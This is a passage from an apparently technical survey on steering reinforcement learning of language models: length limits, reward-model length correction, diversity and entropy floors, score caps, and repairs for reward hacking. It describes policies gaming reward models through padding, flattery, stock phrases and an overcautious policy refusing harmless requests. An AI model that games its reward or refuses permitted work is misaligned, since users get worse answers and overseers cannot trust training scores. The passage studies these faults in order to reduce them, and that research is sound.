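A policy can also fit more into each unit that the limit counts. With a budget of 10 steps, the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained made about 1.9 software calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32 steps. An agent trained without budget penalties made about one. The prompts recommended combining calls, and doing so was a sensible saving in this task. In their gridworld task, however, an agent that plans several moves at once cannot see the result of each move before making the next, and one invalid move wastes the whole turn. The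 equivalent in text would be abbreviations and dense notation, which save tokens but take longer to read. A developer who wants a policy to keep giving explanations under a tight limit has to reward them separately.

### Correcting the reward model instead

Most of the evidence for adaptive length multipliers comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own experiments, and the agents' rewards likewise depended only on whether they completed the task. Padding did not increase the reward in any of these settings. The results show that a limit can control length with a modest loss of accuracy, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents a policy from exploiting a biased reward model.

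An alternative to limiting length is to correct the reward model's scores for length bias. The simplest way is to balance the training data so that the longer response is preferred no more often than the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this for open questions, the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The model had learned little from those comparisons once length no longer predicted which response was preferred.

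Chen and colleagues give the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices. Training also pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation towards one. The policy then trains on the quality output alone. That output's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Policies trained this way beat those trained with a fixed length penalty at similar lengths, according to both GPT-4 and eight student raters. But some length bias remained, as the quality output agreed with people only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter response.

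Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, add two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data: responses with similar content but different lengths, and responses with different content but similar lengths. They report less length bias and policies that write more concisely. An advantage over balancing is that the reward model gets examples of what to judge instead of length.

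The table compares the two remedies on the five-response example by giving the best policy with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ before and after each change. The correction lowers the score of the padded answer C from 2 to its true reward of 0.8.

| Change | Mean length | Padded answer C | Exploit E | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 249 | 42% | 11.4% | 0.60 |
| Limit of 200 tokens | 200 | 26% | 9.4% | 0.64 |
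| Same limit, with E only 60 tokens long | 200 | 35% | 13.3% | 0.57 |
| Corrected score for C | 187 | 18% | 16.1% | 0.52 |

The correction removes more padding than the limit does, but it shifts some of C's probability to the exploit, and the true reward falls. The limit also makes the exploit more common if E is only 60 tokens long.

In the experiments with real reward models, correcting the bias worked better than a fixed length penalty, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with an adaptive limit. Even a perfectly corrected reward model would score a 4,000-token answer above a 400-token one if the longer answer were only slightly better, so a developer who has to pay for those tokens would still need a limit.

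## Setting a floor on diversity

A policy can meet a length limit and still give everyone nearly the same answer. People who ask for story ideas, for example, want several good ones to choose from. Training also requires variety, because a policy can only learn to prefer a better response if it sometimes produces one. A developer can therefore set a floor, which is a minimum value for some measure of diversity. The floor's effect depends heavily on which measure the developer chooses.

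### Five measures that disagree

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over all positions in the sampled responses. Response entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses to one prompt, and equals the expected sum of the token entropies. A simple measure of lexical variety divides the number of different words in a set of responses by the total number of words. To measure variety of meaning, one can count the different ideas in the set, or convert each response into a vector with an embedding model, which gives similar texts nearby vectors, and average the distances between the vectors. Cross-prompt measures compare responses to different prompts.

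Suppose two policies suggest story ideas for 1,000 prompts. The first, a rephraser, has one idea for each prompt and never uses the same idea for two prompts. It states the idea in four words, choosing each at random from two synonyms. The second, a recycler, chooses at random from the same 20 ideas for every prompt. Its first word determines the idea and the 39 words that follow.

| Measure | Rephraser | Recycler |
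|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 0.69 nats | 0.07 nats |
| Entropy per response | 2.77 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Different words as a share of all words, 100 responses | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Different ideas for one prompt | 1 | 20 |
| Different ideas across 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 20 |

A different policy scores highest in each row. A floor of 0.2 nats per token would accept the rephraser and reject the recycler, even though the rephraser gives the same idea ten times when asked for ten ideas.

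Measures of diversity can also move in opposite directions in practice. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended chat prompts with a method closely related to GRPO. The diversity of short word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.514, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192.

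### Why training narrows the output

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that models trained with RLHF coped better with unfamiliar prompts than models trained only on demonstrations, but gave less varied responses on several measures.

Expected reward doesn't include a term for variety, so maximising it can eliminate responses that score only slightly below the best one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the objective rather than to poor exploration. Suppose each update raises a response's log probability in proportion to its reward, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. With a step size of 1, if one response's reward is 0.1 points higher than another's, its odds against the other grow by a factor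 of about 22,000 over 100 updates.

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it does, since the exponential formula never reduces a response's probability to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to compare two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

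If the reference model makes two responses equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the better response becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The other still has a nonzero probability, but in practice it will never be sampled.

With equal rewards, the last term vanishes and $\beta$ has no effect on the ratio. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, however strong the penalty. Swapping the direction of the KL divergence doesn't change this, but it does soften the effect of unequal rewards. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the weaker response would keep a probability of about 0.5%.

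GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of KL coefficients, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually "1", which the starting model was more likely to output.

The formula can't be the whole explanation. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio, and no optimum explains a run that settles on "2". Training can also widen the gap. Suppose the policy answers "1" 60% of the time, answers "2" 20% of the time and gives a malformed answer the other 20%. Training adjusts the logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Per unit of step size, the average update raises the logit of "1" by 0.12 and that of "2" by 0.04. Both answers earn the same reward, but "1" is reinforced more because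 it appears in more samples.

### When narrowing is a fault

On a question with one correct answer, the policy should learn to give only that answer. If there are only two possible answers, a floor of 0.2 nats on the entropy of the final answer would force the policy to be wrong about 5% of the time. A floor on response entropy is less harmful, since the policy can vary its wording or method and still reach the correct answer.

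A loss of diversity can also be a symptom of reward hacking, which a diversity floor may do little to prevent. If flattery earns the highest score, the policy can meet the floor by flattering people in many different ways.

The collapse in the "1 or 2" task was incorrect, but it wasn't hacking, because the reward was accurate. The reward gave the policy no reason to keep both answers. Pan and colleagues make the general point that when satisfactory responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, policy gradient training only increases the total probability of the satisfactory ones. Their ideal policy would also divide that probability equally among them.

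To tell these cases apart, a developer could collect responses that the reference model often produces but the policy almost never does, and ask people to compare them with the policy's current responses. The narrowing is justified if the lost responses are clearly worse, but if they are better, an error in the reward model probably caused it.

### Maximising entropy above a quality floor

The problem can also be reversed, with a floor on quality and entropy as the objective. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), Zahavy and colleagues had already looked for sets of policies that behave as differently as possible while each earns close to the best achievable reward. Pan and colleagues apply a similar idea to a single language model. Their method QEMPO maximises $H(\pi)$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[r] \ge R$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

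$$-\log\pi(y) - 1 + \lambda r(y) - \nu = 0, \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

This is the usual formula without the reference model, so responses with equal rewards get equal probabilities however rare they were before training. A variant, QEMPO-KL, adds a limit on the KL divergence. With $\lambda_1$ as the multiplier on quality and $\lambda_2$ as the multiplier on divergence, the solution is

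$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\lambda_2/(1+\lambda_2)}\,e^{\lambda_1 r(y)/(1+\lambda_2)}.$$

The exponent on the reference probability is below 1, which narrows the gaps between the probabilities of different responses. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, a response that is 16 times as likely as another equally good response under the reference policy becomes four times as likely.

The table shows the effect on an invented prompt with a familiar good answer, a rare good answer and a wrong one. Each good answer has a reward of 1, and the wrong one has a reward of 0.

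| Policy | Familiar | Rare | Wrong | KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0 | 0.61 |
| Usual optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 91.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| QEMPO-KL, same quality, KL limit of 0.20 | 78.1% | 19.5% | 2.3% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| QEMPO, same quality | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| QEMPO-KL formula, $\lambda_1 = 2$, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 71.0% | 17.7% | 11.3% | 0.11 | 0.80 |

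QEMPO selects the highest-entropy policy that meets the quality floor. The usual optimum of equal quality also meets that floor, so QEMPO's policy has at least as much entropy.

The theoretical guarantee for QEMPO-KL is weaker than it seems. Pan and colleagues set the quality floor and the KL limit to the values that the usual optimum reaches. No other policy achieves that quality with so little divergence, so only the usual optimum meets both limits, and QEMPO-KL cannot improve on its entropy.

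Their theorem instead compares the two formulas and shows that QEMPO-KL has at least as much entropy as the usual optimum when $\lambda_1/\lambda_2 = 1/\beta$. The QEMPO-KL formula then equals the usual optimum raised to the power $\lambda_2/(1+\lambda_2)$ and rescaled. This is the same as sampling whole responses from the usual optimum at a temperature of $1 + 1/\lambda_2$. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which raises entropy but can lower quality. In the last row of the table, which meets the condition, the share of wrong answers rises from 2.3% to 11.3%.

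By a further theorem, QEMPO has at least as much entropy as QEMPO-KL if $\lambda \le \lambda_1/(1+\lambda_2)$ and $\lambda\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ is small enough. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was 250 and $\lambda_1/(1+\lambda_2)$ was 71, so the theorem did not apply.

### Measured quality and diversity

Pan and colleagues trained four models on preference pairs. They sampled 16 responses to each test prompt, averaged lexical, semantic and syntactic diversity, and had GPT-4o rate quality. They also tested soft preference learning (Slocum and colleagues, 2025), which splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference model, and weights each separately. Each cell shows diversity, then quality.

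| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 / 6.00 | 41.3 / 5.32 | 37.3 / 7.78 | 39.5 / 7.67 |
| RLHF objective | 40.4 / 6.30 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.0 / 7.80 |
| Soft preference learning | 42.7 / 6.29 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 37.2 / 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 42.9 / 6.54 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 39.2 / 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 42.5 / 6.43 | 44.1 / 5.55 | 38.3 / 7.96 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

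QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than the RLHF objective on all four models with no loss of quality, although its quality gains on the two larger models are within the variation between runs. QEMPO-KL lost quality on both Llama models, as expected, since its settings met the condition above and correspond to a temperature of 1.4. Soft preference learning has optimal policies of the same form as QEMPO-KL, so the large differences between the two probably come from their settings and training rather than the objective.

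Pan and colleagues fixed the multipliers in advance, so training did not hold quality at a chosen floor. Because the reference model no longer keeps out nonsense, QEMPO also depends on the reward model scoring it low enough. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. If $10^{100}$ of them made sense, then at $\lambda = 250$ the nonsense would have to score about 3.4 points lower for the sensible texts to get even half the probability. Pan and colleagues trained for one epoch at a low learning rate, which probably kept their policies too close to the starting models for this to matter.

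When Pan and colleagues rewarded entropy in reinforcement learning on mathematics, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply, because the policy could improve its objective by raising entropy even on wrong answers. Counting entropy only on correct answers stabilised training. Accuracy on a single attempt was then about the same as with the usual method, but as $k$ grew, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts was correct became higher than with the usual method, especially on harder problems.

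### Holding entropy at a target

Most work on verifiable rewards tries to control token entropy directly, partly because learning slows as entropy disappears. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier theoretical work showed that, without entropy control, the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy.

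The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. *Magistral* reports that the effect of such a bonus on 3-billion-parameter models depended on the data. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the models trained only on mathematics, but the same coefficient made entropy explode when the data also included code. A fixed bonus therefore has the same weakness as a fixed penalty.

They changed PPO's upper clipping threshold instead. With the usual threshold of 0.2, PPO stops reinforcing a token that starts at a probability of 1% once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. A higher threshold lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. Magistral's developers manually adjusted the threshold between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable.

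*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an entropy bonus whose coefficient adjusts automatically. The coefficient rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above the target. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target.

| Step | Entropy | Bonus applied | Coefficient for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
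| 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

This rule is close to a primal-dual update, except that the coefficient moves by the same amount whether entropy is slightly or far below the target. With it, the entropy of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally stayed above 0.2, and the model's score on AIME 2024 kept improving.

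*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) aims to keep entropy within a band instead of only above a floor. In its example of a fixed entropy bonus, entropy was stable early in training but fluctuated drastically after step 200. The proposed rule raises the bonus coefficient when entropy is below the band, lowers it when entropy is above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The upper limit protects against the kind of entropy explosion that Mistral saw.

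### Choosing the target

An entropy target that works for one model may be wrong for another. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) observes that initial entropy varies substantially with the base model, the dataset and the sampling temperature. If a model starts at 0.15 nats, a target of 0.2 pushes its entropy up from the first step. If it starts at 1 nat, the same target has no effect until entropy has fallen by 80%. The paper therefore sets the target a chosen percentage below the initial entropy. It applies the bonus only to questions that the policy often gets wrong, so the policy can still settle on one answer to easy questions.

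Adaptive rules still depend on their step size. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that a large coefficient makes entropy rise rapidly, while a small one has no effect. A coefficient that has grown during a long shortfall could therefore push entropy too far above the floor.

Chen and colleagues control entropy through clipping. Making a likely token more likely reduces entropy, and making an unlikely one more likely usually increases it. To increase entropy, their controller therefore raises the upper clipping threshold for unlikely tokens. To reduce entropy, it relaxes the lower threshold for those tokens. One version sets a floor at 20% of the initial entropy. When entropy reaches the floor, the controller raises it until it passes a ceiling, which declines steadily during training. If entropy starts at 1 nat, it can swing between 0.2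 and 0.6 nats halfway through training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Fixed entropy bonus | 50.4% | 46.5% |
| Fixed higher upper threshold | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Floor and declining ceiling | 55.1% | 48.4% |
| Scheduled rise, then fall | 56.1% | 47.4% |

The fixed bonus did slightly worse than no control. The floor helped on both models, but a simple schedule without a floor did better on one of them, so the floor may not have caused the improvement.

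Token entropy is also easy to raise in useless ways. A policy that is otherwise certain of every token could meet a floor of 0.2 nats by spreading 1.2% of its probability evenly over 100,000 other tokens. A 1,000-token response would then contain about 12 random tokens. A verifiable reward would discourage this if the random tokens led to wrong answers, but a lenient reward model might not.

### When entropy stays constant and variety collapses

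Image generators provide an extreme example of a floor on the wrong quantity. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. During reinforcement learning, the model predicts the average result of each step, and the program adds normally distributed noise of a preset size. If the image has $d$ dimensions and the noise at step $t$ has a standard deviation of $s_t$, the policy entropy of that step is

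$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\big(1 + \log(2\pi s_t^2)\big).$$

This formula doesn't depend on the model's weights, so training can change the predicted average but not the entropy. Any floor on policy entropy is therefore either always met or never met.

Suppose an image is a single number. Before training, the model produces values near −5 half the time and near +5 the other half. After training, it always produces values near +5. If the last step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its policy entropy (which can be negative for continuous quantities) is −0.88 nats both before and after training, but the entropy of the finished images falls by 0.69 nats. Measuring image entropy directly would solve the problem, but it is intractable for real flow models.

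Tan and colleagues propose perceptual entropy instead. For each step, the program decodes two versions of the unfinished image, one with the added noise and one without. An image encoder converts both into features that reflect visible content. Apart from a constant, perceptual entropy is the average of

$$\frac{\lVert \text{features with noise} - \text{features without noise}\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}.$$

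The diversity measure is high when the noise changes features that a viewer would notice. Training adds a multiple of this measure to the reward, which proved more stable than adding a separate term to the loss.

They trained the image model FLUX.dev with a version of GRPO, using the preference model PickScore as the reward. To measure diversity, they generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and used two metrics. DINO distance is the average distance between image features from a separate encoder, and the Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct images in a set.

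| Training | PickScore | DINO distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.70 | 2.61 |
| GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 1.69 |
| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 2.02 |
| With policy entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 | 1.74 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.66 | 2.71 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.73 |

The policy entropy bonus preserved almost none of the variety otherwise lost, while the perceptual version preserved most of it or even increased it, but lowered the reward somewhat. Part of the benefit may have come from the bonus adding noise to the reward and so weakening the optimisation. When Tan and colleagues put ordinary policy entropy into the reward in the same way, the DINO distance was still 0.61, although that entropy is constant. Perceptual entropy also measures variation around each step, not differences between finished images,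 so it only indirectly encourages the model to produce very different portraits or rooms.

Language models don't have a fixed noise schedule, and training can freely change their token entropy. But the rephraser shows that they too can have high policy entropy even when their outputs vary little in ways a user would notice.

### Changing the target distribution

Some methods set no floor and instead change the distribution that training aims for. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* divides each reward by the policy's own probability of the outcome. Common outcomes then no longer gain from appearing in more samples. If training treats the divisor as fixed when it computes the gradient, the average update follows the gradient of

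$$\sum_y r(y)\log\pi(y),$$

which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two equally good outcomes end up equally likely. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and can simply keep the policy near the reference model.

This target suits verifiable rewards better than learned ones. Learned scores have an arbitrary zero point, yet adding 100 to every score would make the target almost uniform. With the unshifted scores in the five-response example, the policy would produce the exploit E 60% of the time.

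GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), works as follows.

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses in the batch, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, $z$.
3. Replace the reward of every good response $y$ with $r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, and leave the other rewards alone.

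The added term exactly cancels differences in the reference model's probabilities for good responses, so the optimal policy makes them all equally likely. For the familiar and rare answers above, with $\beta = 0.5$, the term raises the rare answer's reward from 1 to 2.39, and each answer ends up with a probability of 49.4%.

In the "1 or 2" task, many runs with MARA gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The results were less clear on the open-ended chat prompts, where a second reward model scored quality.

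| Training | Held-out reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| Without MARA | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, standard KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, swapped KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved held-out reward and the number of distinct kinds of response, but it did not restore the variety of meaning that training had removed. In one drug discovery task, it found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. MARA's molecules covered fewer structurally distinct groups, 59 compared with 67, but the counts varied enough between runs that this difference may be noise.

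MARA treats every score above the threshold as equally good, even if the response got its score by exploiting the reward model. With a threshold of 1 in the five-response example, responses A, B, C and E all count as good. At $\beta = 1$, MARA raises the exploit's share from 11.4% to 22.9%, because it gives rare responses the largest boost. At $\beta = 0.5$, it cuts the exploit's share from 91.6% to 24.2%, because a score of 6 no longer counts for more than a score of 1.

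## Capping the reward model's score and choosing the limits

A developer can also limit the reward model's score. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed finding the score at which further optimisation starts to do harm, then training the policy to reach that score but not exceed it.

### The proxy point

The proxy point is the proxy reward score beyond which further increases go with a lower true reward. In the five-response example, the best policies under a KL penalty have a proxy point of about 1.26.

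| Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) | Exploit E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (reference) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 1.7% |
| 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 11.4% |

With a single reward model, a score target adds little to a KL limit. The policy that reaches a mean score of 1.26 with the least KL divergence is also the policy with the highest mean score under a KL limit of 0.11 nats. Unlike a KL limit, the target has to change if retraining shifts the reward model's scores.

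The idea is more useful when the reward combines several scores. The scores may stop being reliable at different times, so any single stopping point would be too early for one or too late for another. Fixed weights have a related problem, because the best weights depend on how long training lasts.

### A test with two scores

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two scores to compare each line with the one a person had written. METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns the line the same purpose as the original, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

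Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used the average of six other text metrics as a substitute for true quality. Three measured word overlap with the original line, and the others measured diversity, including vocabulary size. The researchers chose metrics whose average rose and then fell as either score increased, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether the method works when there is a peak to find, but not whether people would prefer the results. It was also small, with most runs taking 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor.

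To find the proxy points, they first trained policies on one score at a time without a KL penalty and noted where the evaluation average peaked. But the scores are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. To account for this, they fitted a surface that predicted the average from both scores. Its highest point was at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the two separate peaks and which no run had reached exactly.

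### Caps compared with targets

They then compared four ways of using the proxy points in training.

| Method | Aim | Condition on each score |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | highest weighted sum of scores | at or below its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | scores as close as possible to the proxy points | none |
| μ-PPO | least divergence from the reference model | at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | least divergence from the reference model | exactly at its proxy point |

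The two methods that minimise divergence had the best evaluation scores, ahead of All-PPO, PPO-SAT and ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since PPO and PPO-SAT each had ten runs for choosing their weights, the same number used to find the proxy points.

One reason to minimise divergence is that a good policy and a bad one can have the same proxy score. In the five-response example, a policy that gives the exploit E 21% of the time and the poor answer D otherwise also has a mean proxy reward of 1.26, but its true reward is −0.21. Maximising the score under a cap of 1.26 doesn't favour either policy, because both are exactly at the cap, whereas minimising divergence at that score favours the better one.

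This can't fully explain the poor result for All-PPO, whose runs also had an adaptive KL penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute it to instability. All-PPO maximises the same scores that it caps, so the multiplier has to grow until it cancels a score's own weight. Any delay in that adjustment sends the score past the cap or back below it. In one example run, the scores and multipliers swung widely.

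PPO-SAT has a different problem, in that its suggested reward may slightly favour responses with the wrong intent. This reward is minus the squared distance between each score and its target. An intent target of 0.48 makes sense only as an average, because a single response scores either 0 or 1. If the penalty applies to individual responses, as the formula suggests, a response with the right intent gets a penalty of 0.27 and one with the wrong intent gets 0.23.

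ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO, possibly because the intent score kept rising beyond its proxy point under μ-PPO.

### How much the thresholds matter

ξ-PPO improved faster at first when the thresholds were 10% lower, at about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR. The policy reached its targets sooner and could then move back towards the reference model, but its evaluation score levelled off lower. Thresholds 10% higher also gave a worse result. The policy kept raising its scores to meet the targets, and the bounded multipliers left the KL term with little or no weight. The jointly fitted proxy points worked better than the two found separately.

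Tripling the training time affected ξ-PPO much less than it affected ordinary PPO, whose fixed weights suited the original training time. This comparison used only three random seeds.

Finding the proxy points in advance takes many runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a peak without needing gradients:

1. Start with three pairs of thresholds near the untrained policy's scores.
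2. Train towards each pair with ξ-PPO and measure the evaluation score on arrival, or after an eighth of the run if the policy hasn't arrived by then.
3. Reflect the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if the worst pair is (0.42, 0.20) and the others are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20), the new pair is (0.48, 0.18).
4. Keep the new pair if it does better, trying a larger step if it does very well and a smaller one if it does badly. Then repeat from step 3.

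The search reached a strong evaluation score in one run of 256,000 steps, whereas the original approach needed ten preliminary runs and a final run of 128,000 steps. One search stopped at a local peak, but others found the highest peak. The researchers caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the first three pairs may already have included a reasonable choice.

### The same method with a learned reward model

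Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, comparing ξ-PPO with their own method, which restricts the policy to familiar tokens. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the data for proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. To set the target, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, recorded the proxy score at which the gold reward peaked in each run, and used the most conservative score.

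The proxy reward stayed near the target, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when over-optimisation starts. ξ-PPO was also unstable, and its response lengths varied more unpredictably than those of any other method.

In theory, only one policy reaches the target with the least divergence, so the gold reward should settle once training finds it. It kept changing, which suggests that training hadn't converged. Large batches may be partly responsible, because they left few updates for adjusting the multiplier. The experiment also used only one reward model, so it didn't test the method's main advantage, which is balancing several scores. The experiment is good evidence that holding a score steady during training doesn't hold quality steady, but weaker evidence against using targets for several rewards.

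### Capping the part of the reward traced to exploits

A cap on the whole score also holds back genuine improvements. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, instead cap only the part of the reward that they trace to exploits. Their method repairs a policy that has already learned to hack:

1. Train a new reward function to tell the hacked policy's responses from those of the model before RLHF. This reconstructs what the policy learned to pursue, without access to the original reward model.
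2. Split each reconstructed score into contributions from separate features, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that describes another network's internal activity with a few active features out of many.
3. Collect about 100 to 500 known examples of hacking. Flag the features that raise the score on these examples and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual.
4. Maximise the remaining, clean part of the reward while keeping the mean contribution of the flagged features below a cap, typically 10% to 20% of its original value. A multiplier enforces the cap.

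In the five-response example, suppose that 5 of E's 6 points come from flagged features, and that repair starts from the policy that gives E 11.4% of the time. If training maximises only the unflagged part of the score, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ towards this policy, E still appears 6.8% of the time, so removing the reward for flagged features only partly reverses its effect. A cap at 20% of the original contribution would reduce E to at most 2.3%.

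Beigi and colleagues found a similar order in their experiments. The first two columns below come from a test with a gold reward model, and the last from a policy that had become overcautious.

| Training | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
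| Clean part, fixed penalty on exploit part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Clean part, cap on exploit part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The cap and the fixed penalty did about equally well. With the cap, developers don't have to tune a penalty weight, but a percentage cap only makes sense if zero is meaningful. As published, the formula includes the reward function's constant term in the exploit part. That constant is arbitrary, so a developer would have to remove it before setting a cap of 20%.

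The method depends on identifying the exploit part correctly. Beigi and colleagues report that over 90% of what it flags is genuine hacking, a measure called precision. In their detailed results, precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity was between 78% and 84%, so it can exceed 90% only at some levels. When a hacked response was randomly paired with an ordinary one, the hacked response had the larger exploit part in 86% to 91% of pairs. For length bias, the figure was 88%, compared with 79% using length alone.

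These figures may overstate how well the detector would work in a run where hacking is rare. A detector of this quality might catch 80% of hacked responses and wrongly flag 20% of ordinary ones. If 5% of responses were hacked, only 17% of the flagged responses would be hacked, so a cap on the flagged part would mostly restrict ordinary responses. An exploit that is missing from the examples is a bigger problem, because its features stay in the clean part, which training maximises. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires some prior knowledge of what hacking looks like.

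### Adding penalties as exploits appear

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that looks for exploits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and may add a description of one habit to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and training subtracts 0.5 points from its score for each habit found. A description leaves the list when no sampled response matches it.

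The experiments used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained on two tasks, counselling and story writing. For counselling, the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and for story writing, on those of readers. Separate benchmarks measured quality.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
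| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Dynalize reduced these habits and prevented most of the decline in quality, though its benchmark scores still fell slightly after their peak. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores might have favoured replies without the habits it had proposed penalising. But Dynalize still did better when a different model, Kimi-K3, was the judge, with a final score of 4.06, compared with 3.54 without it.

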